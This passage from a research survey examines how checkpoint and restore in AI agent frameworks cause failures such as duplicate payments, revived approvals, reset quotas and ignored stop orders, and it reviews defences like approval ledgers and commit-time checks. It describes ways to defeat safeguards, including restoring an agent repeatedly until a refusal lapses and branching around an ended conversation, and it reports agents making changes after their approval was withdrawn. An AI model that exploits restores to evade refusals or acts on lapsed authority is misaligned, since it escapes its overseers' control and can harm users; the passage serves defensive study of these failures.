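The first failure that Wu and colleagues describe is incomplete state, in which the checkpoint omits part of the agent system that a later step needs. In one of their examples, an agent validates a deployment manifest, a file that tells servers which software to run. The framework's checkpoint includes a note that the manifest is valid, but not the manifest, which is in a temporary workspace. After a crash, the framework restores the note, but the workspace restarts from its original template. The agent then deploys a manifest that it never checked. A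 counter would not have detected this, because the note came from the latest checkpoint.

State that a rollback omits can also end up newer than the state it restores. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing turns from a conversation does not undo file writes the agent made during those turns. It also describes a less visible leftover, working data from the cancelled turns that stays on the server running the language model.

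A checkpoint can cover both the note and the file and still fail if it captures them at different times. Suppose an agent patches a vulnerable file, tests it and notes that the tests passed. A restore then combines the conversation from after the tests with the file from before the patch, so the agent reads its note and submits the vulnerable file. Wu and colleagues call this inconsistent state. As with messages between programs, a checkpoint that contains an effect must also contain its cause. The test result depended on the patch, so the two must be saved together.

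Saving more state prevents the manifest error. It helps with the patched file only if the system also saves the parts at the same moment and restores them together. Cline deliberately lets users restore the files without the other parts.

Even a complete and consistent checkpoint can contain outdated facts about the outside world. Suppose an agent saves a list of current employees who may receive sensitive documents, and one of them later leaves the company. If a restore brings back the old list, the agent can send documents to a former employee. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates restoring a state from deciding whether it is still fit for use, because a sound snapshot can contain a plan whose assumptions no longer hold. In this example, the agent's software could check the list against the staff directory before each mailing. Wu and colleagues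 found no general mechanism for such checks in any of the systems they reviewed.

The wording of an agent's notes can make this worse. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 expressions in saved state whose meaning depended on context, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". After a restore, "now" refers to a different time. They recommend recording concrete values instead. For example, a note that the agent approved version 12 of the staff list would let the software detect that the list has since reached version 13.

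Divergent replay happens because a restored agent usually repeats the steps that followed the checkpoint and may get different results. In the paper's example, an agent that prepares software releases runs a random selection of tests. One test finds a defect, but the agent fails before saving the result. After the restore, it draws a different selection, which misses the defect, and the release goes ahead. Each test run was legitimate, but the restore replaced a failure with a pass. Somebody who could trigger restores could keep doing so until a refusal became an approval. The agent can also apply an approval to the wrong action if it obtained the approval for one plan and then follows another.

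The remaining failure, unrecorded effects, includes the duplicate payments that Zheng and colleagues produced. A restore can also make an agent lose track of something it created. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that requests a new access credential from a cloud service and fails before recording its identifier. The restored agent requests a second credential and manages only that one. The first stays active, and the agent will never revoke it because it has no record of that credential.

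Wu and colleagues also demonstrated three attacks, on Hermes, Cline and LangGraph, in which someone with limited influence over an agent's work exploited an ordinary restore to cause a harmful action.

### Restoring 1,735 runs

To measure how common the failures are, the team used 347 tasks from two public collections. Of these, 241 came from Terminal-Bench and involved command-line work, such as configuring a system or training a small model. The other 106 came from AgentBench and involved operating-system commands, database queries and a simulated household. An agent running on the DeepSeek-V4 model attempted every task in each of the five frameworks, for a total of 1,735 runs.

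For each run, the team then used a chain of AI agents to reconstruct which steps depended on which pieces of state, mark the pieces that mattered for security, and list possible failures. The team chose one checkpoint per run at random and restored it with the system's own restore function. They counted a possible failure only if it appeared after the restore. To test for divergent replay, they repeated the steps after the checkpoint three times.

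The table gives the share of the 347 tasks in which each failure appeared:

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete state | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent state | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28.2% |
| Outdated outside facts | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11.4% |
| Divergent replay | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 67.7% |
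| Unrecorded effects | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

In total, the team found 1,166 runs with incomplete state, 489 with inconsistent state, 198 with outdated outside facts, 1,174 with divergent replay and 40 with unrecorded effects. Many runs had more than one failure.

Most of the differences between the systems come from what their checkpoints cover. LangGraph and CrewAI leave out files, so they often had incomplete state. But each saves its own records at a single point in the workflow, and neither produced an inconsistent checkpoint. Hermes and Cline include the project's files, which they must keep consistent with the conversation, and they produced all 489 cases of inconsistent state. E2B had neither problem because its snapshots capture files and memory together.

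E2B's zeros depend on how a developer uses the sandbox. A snapshot of files alone would lose the running programs. The agent's own software can also run outside the sandbox and send commands into it, in which case restoring the sandbox would leave old files alongside a newer conversation, much as Cline does.

The zeros for CrewAI and Cline on outdated outside facts are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues attribute CrewAI's zero to its saving at the start of a task, before the agent has learned anything about the outside world. But according to both CrewAI's manual and the paper's own description of the experiment, the default is to save at the end of each task. If the explanation is right, the zero reflects when the test saved its checkpoints, and a different schedule might produce failures. Cline's zero isn't evidence of immunity either, because the team's attack on Cline relied on this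 same failure.

Broad snapshots slow agents down, which helps explain why so many systems save less. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that saving a sandbox's full state after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a machine. More than three quarters of turns changed nothing that a restore would need, so the paper's system inspects the effects of each turn and saves only when necessary.

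### What the rates measure

Wu and colleagues use "security-relevant" very broadly, for any state or output that could make the task fail or change its outcome if it were different. A missing software package would qualify if the agent needed it to finish, as would a database query that returned a different result on the second attempt and led to a wrong answer. Both are real faults, but they do not let an agent exceed its budget or ignore an instruction. The 67.2 and 67.7 percent are better read as the share of runs in which a restore could affect the result than as a rate of security failures.

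An experiment by Wu, Chang and colleagues supports this reading. They took 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent could normally complete and interrupted each one once. A live model finished 28 percent of the tasks when they restored only the conversation, and 34 percent when they also restored the files. Starting again from the beginning always worked, but took about one and a half times as long as an uninterrupted run. Missing state is a common obstacle for restored agents, and the harm in these tests was unfinished tasks.

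The rate for divergent replay also depends on the number of attempts. If one different result in three was enough to count, as the paper's wording suggests, the 67.7 percent is compatible with an average of anywhere from 31 to 68 percent per repeat. The lower figure applies if every run was equally likely to diverge, and the higher one if some runs always diverged and the rest never did.

For unrecorded effects, the bias goes the other way. Most of the tasks involved local files, databases or simulations, and few did anything lasting to an outside service, so the agents had few outside actions, such as payments, that they could repeat by mistake. The 2.3 percent is therefore a poor guide to agents that pay invoices or write to customers all day. The study does not report a separate rate for runs that had outside effects.

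Choosing checkpoints at random makes the systems easier to compare, but people and software don't choose them that way. After a crash, a framework usually resumes from the latest checkpoint, which leaves fewer steps to repeat and less time for outside facts to change. A user who wants to undo a mistake may go back much further. The study also doesn't measure how often agents need a restore.

Wu and colleagues checked their automated analysis by labelling every case by hand. They found that 98.7 percent of the failures it reported matched their labels, and that it caught 99.9 percent of the failures they had labelled. By their figures, about 40 of the 1,166 reports of incomplete state were false alarms, and the analysis missed about four cases of unrecorded effects. These errors hardly change the totals. The check shows that the software applied the team's definitions correctly, but because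 the team wrote both the definitions and the labels, it cannot show whether outside experts would call the same cases security failures.

Wu and colleagues also built attacks around 30 of the failures they had found, and all 30 succeeded. This is better evidence of danger than the overall rates, although the attacks require an attacker who can already plant instructions that the agent follows. They acknowledge that whether someone can exploit a failure depends on the application and on what the attacker controls.

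They warn against using the results to rank the systems by security, because the systems save their state at different intervals. E2B doesn't save automatically, so the team took a snapshot after every completed tool call. A developer who took one every hour would restore much older states. The failures also differ in severity. A system that often loses track of a running program may be safer than one that repeats a payment, even rarely.

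Khan's tests count how many times each action runs, so they don't require deciding what is security-relevant. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restore continues without rerunning completed work, but in version 1.15.2 a completed workflow step ran a second time. CrewAI had rebuilt its own running total from the starting values, so the total looked correct, and the duplicate appeared only in a separate record of outside effects. LangGraph 1.2.9 also repeated a step after a crash, even though it had already saved the result. If a repeated step charged a customer's card, the customer would pay twice. Khan gives no estimate of how often these failures happen in practice.

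A perfect restore would still leave many failed tasks unsolved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace the cause of failure in 95 runs by teams of agents. Returning the agents to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have carried out again after a restore.

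### Recording an action before or after it happens

Wu and colleagues tested whether recording each action before carrying it out would prevent unrecorded effects. They took 96 short workflows that had lasting effects on outside services and built two versions of each, one that recorded the action first and one that recorded it afterward. They interrupted every run between these two steps and let the framework recover from its latest checkpoint. A recovery failed if the agent repeated an action that had already taken effect or skipped one that had not.

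| Action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 (93.8%) | 93 (96.9%) |

These rates are so high because every interruption came at the one point where the record did not match the outside world. They do not measure how often a real crash would happen at that point. The difference between 90 and 93 is too small to show that either order is better.

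The two orders have very different consequences, though. Suppose the agent has spent $80 of its $100 daily limit and is about to pay a $20 bill. If it pays first and crashes before recording the payment, its record still shows $80, so it pays the bill again and the day's total reaches $120. If it records the payment first and crashes before paying, its record shows $100 and it stays within its limit, but the bill remains unpaid. For budgets and single-use approvals, recording first is safer because a crash can leave the agent with less authority than it should have, but not more. For an urgent warning to a customer, however, sending it twice may be better than not sending it at all.

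How long an action stays unrecorded depends partly on settings. LangGraph can wait to save until a run ends or pauses, save in the background while the next step runs, or finish saving before the next step begins. The last setting is the most reliable, but a payment made mid-step still goes unrecorded until the save at the end of that step. If an automatic save fails in CrewAI, it logs the error and the agents keep working.

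Memoir handles the same gap by saving each request before acting on it, and an agent's software can similarly keep a ledger outside the checkpoint. The software records the planned $20 payment and its idempotency key before paying, then marks the entry as complete afterwards. If it crashes in between, the restored agent finds an unfinished entry and can send the identical request with the same key.

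Wu and colleagues likewise recommend durable records of outside effects, idempotency guarantees and transactions, which make several changes take effect together or not at all. All of these need some cooperation from the external service. If a service accepts no idempotency keys and offers no way to look up earlier requests, the ledger can still show that the outcome is unknown, and the software can ask a person before retrying.

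## One approval and many single-use tokens

Suppose a user confirms a $500 transfer to Bob, and the agent receives a token that works only once. The agent sends the payment, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, so it requests permission to make the same transfer. The server that issues tokens finds that the first one is spent and issues a second. Bob receives $1,000, even though each token was used only once.

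CapLease, a research design from August 2026, aims to prevent this failure. It calls the failure semantic replay because the agent repeats an approved action without reusing the old token. Semantic replay can happen without a restore, whereas authority resurrection requires one that brings back a used token.

### Counting uses of the approval

A list of spent tokens doesn't block a second token issued under the same approval, because the second token has a new number. The CapLease paper shows that no check on token numbers alone can prevent this. The issuer has to keep a lasting record of what the user approved and how much of that approval remains, and the record must never return to an earlier state.

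The record describes an authorisation instance, which consists of an action, a confirmation event and a budget. The action is the exact operation, such as sending $500 to Bob. The confirmation event is the particular occasion on which the user agreed to it. The budget, b, is the number of times the action may happen, which is one for this transfer. Three totals must stay within the budget:

authorisations issued ≤ b, requests admitted ≤ b, outside effects ≤ b

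An admitted request is one that the ledger lets through for execution, and an outside effect is a payment that actually happens. The number of admitted requests can differ from the number of payments, because an agent may get permission and never use it, or the bank may carry out one admitted request twice.

A key computed from the action alone can block a second $500 payment that the user wants. Including the confirmation event prevents this, because when the user confirms another $500 for Bob, that confirmation starts a new instance with its own budget. The ledger still rejects the request if the agent repeats it without a new confirmation.

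The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can allow semantic replay. It gives an agent a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy and until when. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, point out that AP2 does not require anyone to check that a mandate is used only once. They propose a verifier that records a nonce from each mandate and rejects any second use. In their simulations, the verifier stopped every replay, while checking only signatures and expiry dates stopped none. But each nonce belongs to a single mandate, so if an agent obtained two mandates under one approval, the verifier would accept both.

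### From Issued to Committed

CapLease takes the $500 transfer through three recorded states:

1. **Issued.** The ledger finds no earlier record of this action and confirmation, so it creates one with a budget of one and gives the agent an authorisation.
2. **Prepared.** Before the payment request leaves, the ledger reserves the only slot in the budget and fixes a key, k, for the bank.
3. **Committed.** The bank pays and returns a receipt, and the ledger marks the slot as complete.

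The system can crash between any two of these steps:

| Moment of the crash | Ledger shows | Does Bob have the money? | After the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ledger reserves the slot | Issued | No | The agent continues with the authorisation it has |
| After the reservation, before the bank pays | Prepared | No | The system sends the request with key k, and the bank pays |
| After the bank pays, before the receipt arrives | Prepared | Yes | The system sends the request with key k, and the bank returns the first receipt |

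The ledger shows Prepared in both of the last two cases, so it doesn't distinguish them, but the right response to both is the same. Freeing the slot after the crash would be dangerous, because the agent could then start a new payment with a new key. The ledger reserves the slot in one indivisible step, so two copies of the agent cannot both claim it.

### What the bank has to remember

The ledger can limit how many requests it admits, but only the bank can ensure that a repeated request takes effect only once. CapLease tested this with a service that ignored keys. When a crash came after the effect but before the receipt, the retry duplicated the effect, even though the ledger's records were correct.

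Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, explain why better software on the agent's side cannot fix this in general. An agent that doesn't know whether a payment went through can send it again and risk paying twice. It can assume success and risk leaving the bill unpaid, or request a refund for a payment that may never have happened. It can also wait, which leaves the task unfinished. The agent can resolve the uncertainty only if the service provides a way to do so, such as a status page or a safe way to repeat the request.

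Even a service that accepts keys may not store them for long. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* gives a window of 30 days for version 2 of its API and at least 24 hours for version 1. Nuvei's *idempotency support* describes a window of 15 minutes, after which a request with the same key counts as new. If the agent's machine crashed in the Prepared state and came back an hour later, resending the payment to Nuvei could pay Bob twice. The recovery software must therefore account for each service's window and, once it has passed, should look up the payment or ask a person.

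A saved reply may also lack the receipt the ledger needs. Under version 1, if the original response was a server error, Stripe repeats that error when the request is resent. Under version 2, Stripe tries to finish the failed work instead.

Some payment protocols for agents don't guarantee a stable key. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled four of them in Tamarin and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. In a draft for the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), the server adds a charge to the session's spending total before it sends its response. If the response is lost and the client retries, the server can count the same request twice. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) requires an idempotency key when an agent uses its ordinary web interface, but not when the agent completes the same purchase through a tool connection.

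Jiang and colleagues also reproduced a case in which the payment succeeded but the delivery failed. A client that started over paid twice, while one that retried the delivery with its original credential paid once. Their remedy for the lost response is much like CapLease's. The server stores the request's key, cost and result in one step, and a retry gets the stored result. Their models show what the specifications allow, but a particular company's software may have extra checks. They could not test the MPP spending flaw in running code because the software they examined did not yet include the affected feature.

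### How often agents ask again

To measure how often semantic replay might occur, CapLease's designers gave agents from three model families tasks in which the outcome of an action was uncertain. In 10,152 runs, the agents made 4,036 equivalent repeat requests, a rate of 39.8 percent. The rate was 58 percent after a lost acknowledgement, 46 percent after a timeout, 31 percent after an ambiguous result, and 24 percent after a delegation or restart. Across the model families, the rate ranged from 36 to 44 percent.

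Every run included an uncertain outcome, so the 39.8 percent rate does not apply to ordinary work. A repeat request also does not necessarily result in a duplicate payment. In Li's tests, the strongest models usually checked the outcome before trying again. But in the CapLease tests, a server that tracked only token numbers issued a new token for all 4,036 requests.

The designers then compared several defences on 282 workflows. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard check whether an agent has the authority to take an action. SUDP, by Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. The agent proposes an operation, the user signs a grant for that operation alone, and a separate custodian uses the secret to carry it out. The table shows how often each failure got through:

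| Defence | Unauthorised first action | Altered details | New token for a used approval | Old token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Counting uses only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
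| Server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 100 percent result for SUDP depends on how the test defined an approval. In the test, a repeat request received a new grant under the user's earlier confirmation. Yu and colleagues instead treat the signed grant as the user's authorisation, so a person who signs twice has approved two operations. That person would see the second request but might not know that the first payment had gone through. SUDP also allows another agent to sign, and an agent that signed every plausible request could turn one human decision into any number of grants.

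The server ledger in the last row is an ordinary database. It matched CapLease in every comparison, as expected, because the designers gave both the same stored state and a payment service that honoured keys. The result shows that the protection comes from the record, not the token's format. CapLease adds a signed authorisation that separate components can pass along and inspect. If one server handles an agent's approvals and payments, its owner could use a plain database instead.

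In another test, the designers killed and restarted the system on 12,000 schedules. No used approval became valid again, and with a service that honoured keys, no action happened twice. In another 7,896 tests, with budgets of one, two, five and ten uses, no budget was exceeded, and legitimate requests could still use their full budgets. The three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, which is negligible next to a call to a language model.

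But a refusal can leave an agent stuck. Agents safely finished only nine of 100 recovery tasks. With structured feedback, they finished 37, and when they could also replan using the reason for the refusal, they finished 55.

### Reworded requests and wrong labels

To detect a repeated action, the ledger must match requests that mean the same thing but are worded differently. For example, "500 USD" and "$500.00" should count as the same amount. CapLease converts each request to a standard form, with separate rules for each tool. In a test with 648 pairs of requests, these rules reduced the share of equivalent requests that went undetected from 13.9 to 0.9 percent, and never treated two different actions as the same. The remaining 0.9 percent matters because an agent that keeps rewording its request may eventually find a version that the rules miss.

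CapLease also depends on a correct description of each tool, because a tool that only reads data needs less checking than one that sends money. When the designers wrongly labelled tools with side effects as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 test cases (97.1 percent) ended in an unsafe action. With correct labels, none did. Treating text from an outside source as if it came from the user led to unsafe actions in 94.1 percent of cases.

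Signing the label prevents someone from changing it later. In tests on 27 high-risk tools, the system rejected every altered label when the originals were signed and accepted every one when they were not. But if the tool's developer wrote the wrong label, the system will still accept it, because the signature only shows that the label hasn't changed.

Wrong labels are a practical concern because many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard in which each tool's developer supplies the labels. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. The standard treats these labels as hints that software should rely on only when they come from a trusted server.

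Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 MCP tools and found that at least 52.8 percent were marked as read-only. Without one publisher that supplied almost half of the tools, the figure was 26 percent. They did not run any of the tools, so they could not tell how many of those labels are wrong. MCP's labels also have no field for an idempotency key. A developer can add a key to a tool, but the agent's software has to be set up separately for each tool that has one.

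### Rolling back the ledger

CapLease's formal guarantee, Proposition 1, assumes that nobody can roll back the ledger. If an administrator restores a backup from before the transfer, the ledger loses its record of the user's confirmation, just as a restored server can lose its list of used tokens. The ledger then creates a new instance with a full budget if someone presents that confirmation again.

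The bank's memory is then the last defence, but it helps only if the ledger computes key k from the action and the confirmation, so that the same inputs produce the same key again.

The 12,000 crash tests do not cover a rollback of the ledger, because killing a process leaves the latest contents of its database on the disk, whereas a rollback replaces them with older ones. CapLease therefore moves the freshness problem from the agent's memory to the ledger. This still helps, because one small ledger is easier to protect than every checkpoint and sandbox an agent might use. If the owner doesn't trust the host, a monotonic counter can protect the ledger, as it does an enclave's saved state.

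After an honest restore, a simpler precaution would be to reject every confirmation from before the restore and ask users to confirm again. Short expiry times also limit the damage. The verifier that Lan and colleagues propose rejects expired mandates, so rolling back its list of nonces could revive only mandates that have not expired.

### Approvals that lapse before the action

A ledger can count an approval correctly and still let the agent act on it too late. A manager might approve a change to a support ticket, then withdraw the approval while the agent prepares the request. A colleague might also edit the ticket in a way that makes the manager's decision out of date. CapLease's tests included revocations before an action, but not changes in the facts behind an approval.

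*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service checks the approval when it makes the change. The approval must still be valid and cover the exact action. The facts it depended on must not have changed, any earlier steps it required must be complete, and the part of the agent's work that sends the request must still be allowed to act.

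All the evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose approval 3 is still valid but applies to version 7 of a ticket, which is now at version 8. Approval 4 applies to version 8, but the manager has revoked it. A system that checked each condition separately could take the valid permission from approval 3 and the current version from approval 4, and allow a change that no valid approval covers. CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, looks for a single approval that meets every condition.

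CommitGate checks the evidence before it sends the request, but the manager could revoke the approval a moment later. The service therefore checks again in the same indivisible step that makes the change. In tests on three services, rechecking only before this step allowed every change whose approval became invalid after the recheck, while checking within the step blocked them all.

This is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. The approval service issues a reservation, a short-lived permission that works once for one exact action, and the second service uses it up as it makes the change. If the manager revokes the approval after the reservation is issued, the agent can still act until the reservation expires. A shorter expiry time reduces how long the agent can do this, but it can also block legitimate work. With 16 workers sharing one client program, almost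 no requests finished within 100 milliseconds. When each worker had its own client program and they were changing different records, more than 95 percent did.

Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, that let Cursor, OpenClaw or Claude Code act beyond an approval. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product did. For example, a dialog might show a command but hide some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script. OpenClaw accounts for 13 of the 17, and the collection doesn't show how common such failures are.

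He also tested whether models notice when an approval lapses. Five models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many of 36 runs without a protected service ended with the task complete but unauthorised:

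| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The figures for Fable exclude runs in which Anthropic's safety filter refused a request. Without a signal, the agents had no way to discover some of the changes, so those failures are weak evidence about their judgement. But they could have discovered 14 of the 36 by rereading the records, and the four models with complete data still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those cases. The status tool mainly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. A notice was much more effective, but it cannot help if the approval lapses after the agent's last check.

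Software that asks for human approval can have the same gap. LangChain's approval feature shows a person the proposed action, waits for approval, then carries out the action without checking whether anything has changed. When tests changed the facts during the wait, it made all 28 unauthorised changes without Santos-Grueiro's checks and none with them.

An agent can continue its task after the service refuses a request. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish software after the owner had silently revoked permission for the live site. The protected service refused all 12 attempts. In 11 cases, the agent then published to a test site, which its instructions allowed and for which it had separate permission. In the other case, it stopped. Without the approval check, all 12 releases went to the live site.

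A standard measure of success can hide such failures. On three customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the agent's permission just before the agent changed a customer's record. The benchmark gave a full score to every run that made the unauthorised change, because it checked only whether the final database matched the expected one.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, notes that the protocol doesn't tie a payment receipt to the period in which its mandate was valid. It concludes that an old receipt can therefore settle a payment whose authorisation has lapsed.

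Commit-time authorisation does not by itself limit how often an agent uses an approval. If the approval for Bob's $500 remains valid, it can justify a second payment unless the policy specifies that each use consumes it. A payment service therefore needs both the count that CapLease keeps and a check at the moment of payment.

Santos-Grueiro's machine-checked proofs assume that the record of used reservations only grows, and they do not cover crash recovery or rollback across several machines. His check for outdated approvals also assumes that version numbers never decrease. If an administrator restored the ticket system from a backup, a ticket could go back from version 8 to version 7, and approval 3 would look current again.

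## Rate limits, refusals and stop orders after a restore

Restoring an old state can bring back a used approval. It can also reset a count of sent messages, erase a refusal, or make an agent resume work its user told it to stop.

### Two checks on one message

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for developers to specify what an agent may do, and a program that checks each tool call against these rules before the tool runs. The core of the program is written in Lean, which also lets a computer check proofs about the code.

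In the main example, an agent may send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. A quota limits the number of sends. The user's permissions and the application's own rules each have a quota with its own counter, and a send must fit within both. A permit is a reviewer's approval of one exact call, including the recipient and the text. It works once, so the agent needs a new permit even if it produces the same text again.

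An agent needs both an unused permit and remaining quota to send the report. When the team raised the quota from one to two, the agent could send the report twice, provided that a reviewer approved each send. With a quota of one, the team searched more than 12 million steps, covering sequences of up to eight events, and found no way to send it twice.

When Agenra allows a send, it counts the message against the quotas and marks the permit as used before it calls the mail tool. If the tool then fails, Agenra restores neither the quotas nor the permit, because the message may still have reached Alice. But if the message never left, it stays unsent until somebody grants the agent more authority. Any system that records an action before taking it has this kind of drawback.

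By contrast, Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps with AI, returns failed messages to the user's periodic quota of free messages. That suits a quota that rations a free service, where an extra attempt does little harm.

Dyad's quota also refills when the period ends, which Agenra's model does not cover. Agenra can therefore enforce one message per task, but its proofs do not extend to a rate limit such as ten messages an hour. A restore can defeat a rate limit by bringing back an old record that shows too few messages, or one that shows a period that has since expired, which causes the software to start a new period with a full quota.

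### A failed call and a restart

Suppose the agent has a quota of one message and one permit. It sends the report, and Alice receives it, but the mail server's reply gets lost. Then the machine restarts. Whether the agent can send again depends on which state the software loads:

| Moment | Quota left | Permit | Can the agent send? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the send | 1 | Unused | Yes |
| After the failed call | 0 | Used | No |
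| Restart with the latest state | 0 | Used | No |
| Restart as a new task | 1 | None | Only with a new permit |
| Restart from a copy made before the send | 1 | Unused | Yes |

A new task starts with a full quota but no permits, so a reviewer has another chance to prevent the duplicate, but only if they know about the first message. Restoring the old copy brings back both the quota and the permit, so Alice receives a second report without anyone approving it.

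Agenra's proofs cover a single task that starts with no permits and makes one call at a time. Within that task, every protected call uses up a permit for exactly that call, and no permit allows two calls, even if a tool fails. Under the rules for Alice's report, the agent can call the mail tool at most once. Shivakumar and colleagues exclude resets and what a remote service does with a call from these results, so a faulty mail server could still deliver one message twice. A long-running process holds the counters, and a restart could clear them unless the application keeps them elsewhere.

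Most of the proofs concern changes to an agent's permissions. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second. Agenra counts each deletion against the first permission that allows it. If a developer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, and the agent can no longer delete B but can delete A again. In a test with 51 such changes, Agenra's checks approved all 21 that kept every existing workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one. Rebuilding the agent's limits after a restore therefore requires a record of which permission each deletion used, not just the total number of deletions.

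### Repeated tries at a refusal

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time. If the chance of such a lapse is p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one lapse in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 percent, the chance grows as follows:

| Tries | Chance of at least one lapse |
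|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Restoring a checkpoint lets someone repeat a request that the agent refused, and the agent's restored memory has no record of the earlier refusals. If the action is irreversible, that person needs the agent to comply only once. In divergent replay, repeating a test run can similarly turn a failure into a pass.

The tries are not always independent. If the software returns a stored reply, or the model's output is completely fixed, all 100 tries give the same answer and the chance of a lapse stays at 1 percent. The 1 percent may also be an average over many different requests. If a model always complies with one request in 100 and always refuses the rest, repeating a request changes nothing. So if only the 1 percent average is known, the chance of a lapse in 100 tries at one randomly chosen request is between 1 and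 63 percent.

Without a restore, earlier refusals stay in the conversation and may make the model more or less likely to comply on a later try. A restore removes them, so the tries are closer to independent.

The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn from testing. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of whether agent frameworks obey approvals and stop commands, notes that a behaviour with a true rate of 3 percent has a 4.8 percent chance of never appearing in 100 runs. A developer who sees no lapses in 100 tests therefore can't rule out a rate of almost 3 percent. At that rate, 100 independent tries from one checkpoint would produce at least one lapse about 95 percent of the time.

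A limit on tries makes it much harder to get past a refusal by restoring the agent and asking again. If the agent wrongly complies 1 percent of the time and the service blocks the request after three tries, the total chance that it complies is about 3 percent. Like a spending total, the count has to cover all copies of the agent and be stored outside its restorable state, or each restore would reset it to zero.

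The service could instead record the refusal and return it whenever it receives the same request again. It would then need a way to recognise a reworded request, as an approval ledger does, and a mistaken refusal would stand until somebody removed it.

There is less direct evidence on refusals than on payments. Zheng et al. and Wu et al. restored agents and counted repeated payments and other actions, but neither team returned an agent to the moment before a refusal and counted how often it then complied. In the closest result from Khan's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a task involving a cancellation, and in 20 of 100 runs it looked up the relevant information but replied without taking the final action. Khan calls this "a disposition, not an enforced guarantee". If the runs were independent, a second try would raise the chance of the agent acting at least once from 80 to 96 percent.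 But the request was ordinary, so the result is weak evidence of how firmly models refuse harmful requests.

### Branches of an ended conversation

One widely available product lets users go back to a point before the model ended a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that the two models could end conversations in the company's consumer chat apps. The feature is for extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. Claude may use it only as a last resort after several failed attempts to redirect the conversation, or when the user asks. Anthropic instructs Claude not to use it if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

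After Claude ends a conversation, the user cannot send new messages in it. In Anthropic's illustration, Claude warns the user that this is permanent. But the user can start a new conversation immediately, or edit an earlier message in the ended one, which creates a new branch from that point. Anthropic allows these edits so that people do not lose long conversations that matter to them.

When the model ends a conversation, it ends only one branch. In a new branch, the model decides again without seeing the later messages from the old one. This would be a weak limit on repeated attempts, but Anthropic developed the feature mainly to let AI models leave distressing interactions, in case they have welfare that matters morally. A limit on repeated harmful requests would have to count them across all of a user's branches and conversations.

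### Actions that continue after a stop

Unlike a refusal, an order from a user to stop should not depend on the model. Khan tested whether six frameworks enforce such orders, using small workflows without a language model. He checked that nothing happened while a run waited for approval, that rejected actions never happened, that resuming did not repeat an action, and that no action took effect after a cancellation or timeout. The table shows which failures he found:

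| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Earlier action repeats on resume | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
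| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | No result | Yes | Yes |

In the Python frameworks, the failures after cancellation involved tools on a separate thread, which continued after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the frameworks where Khan also tested tools that could be interrupted, those tools stopped properly. A user cannot easily tell which kind of tool an agent is using.

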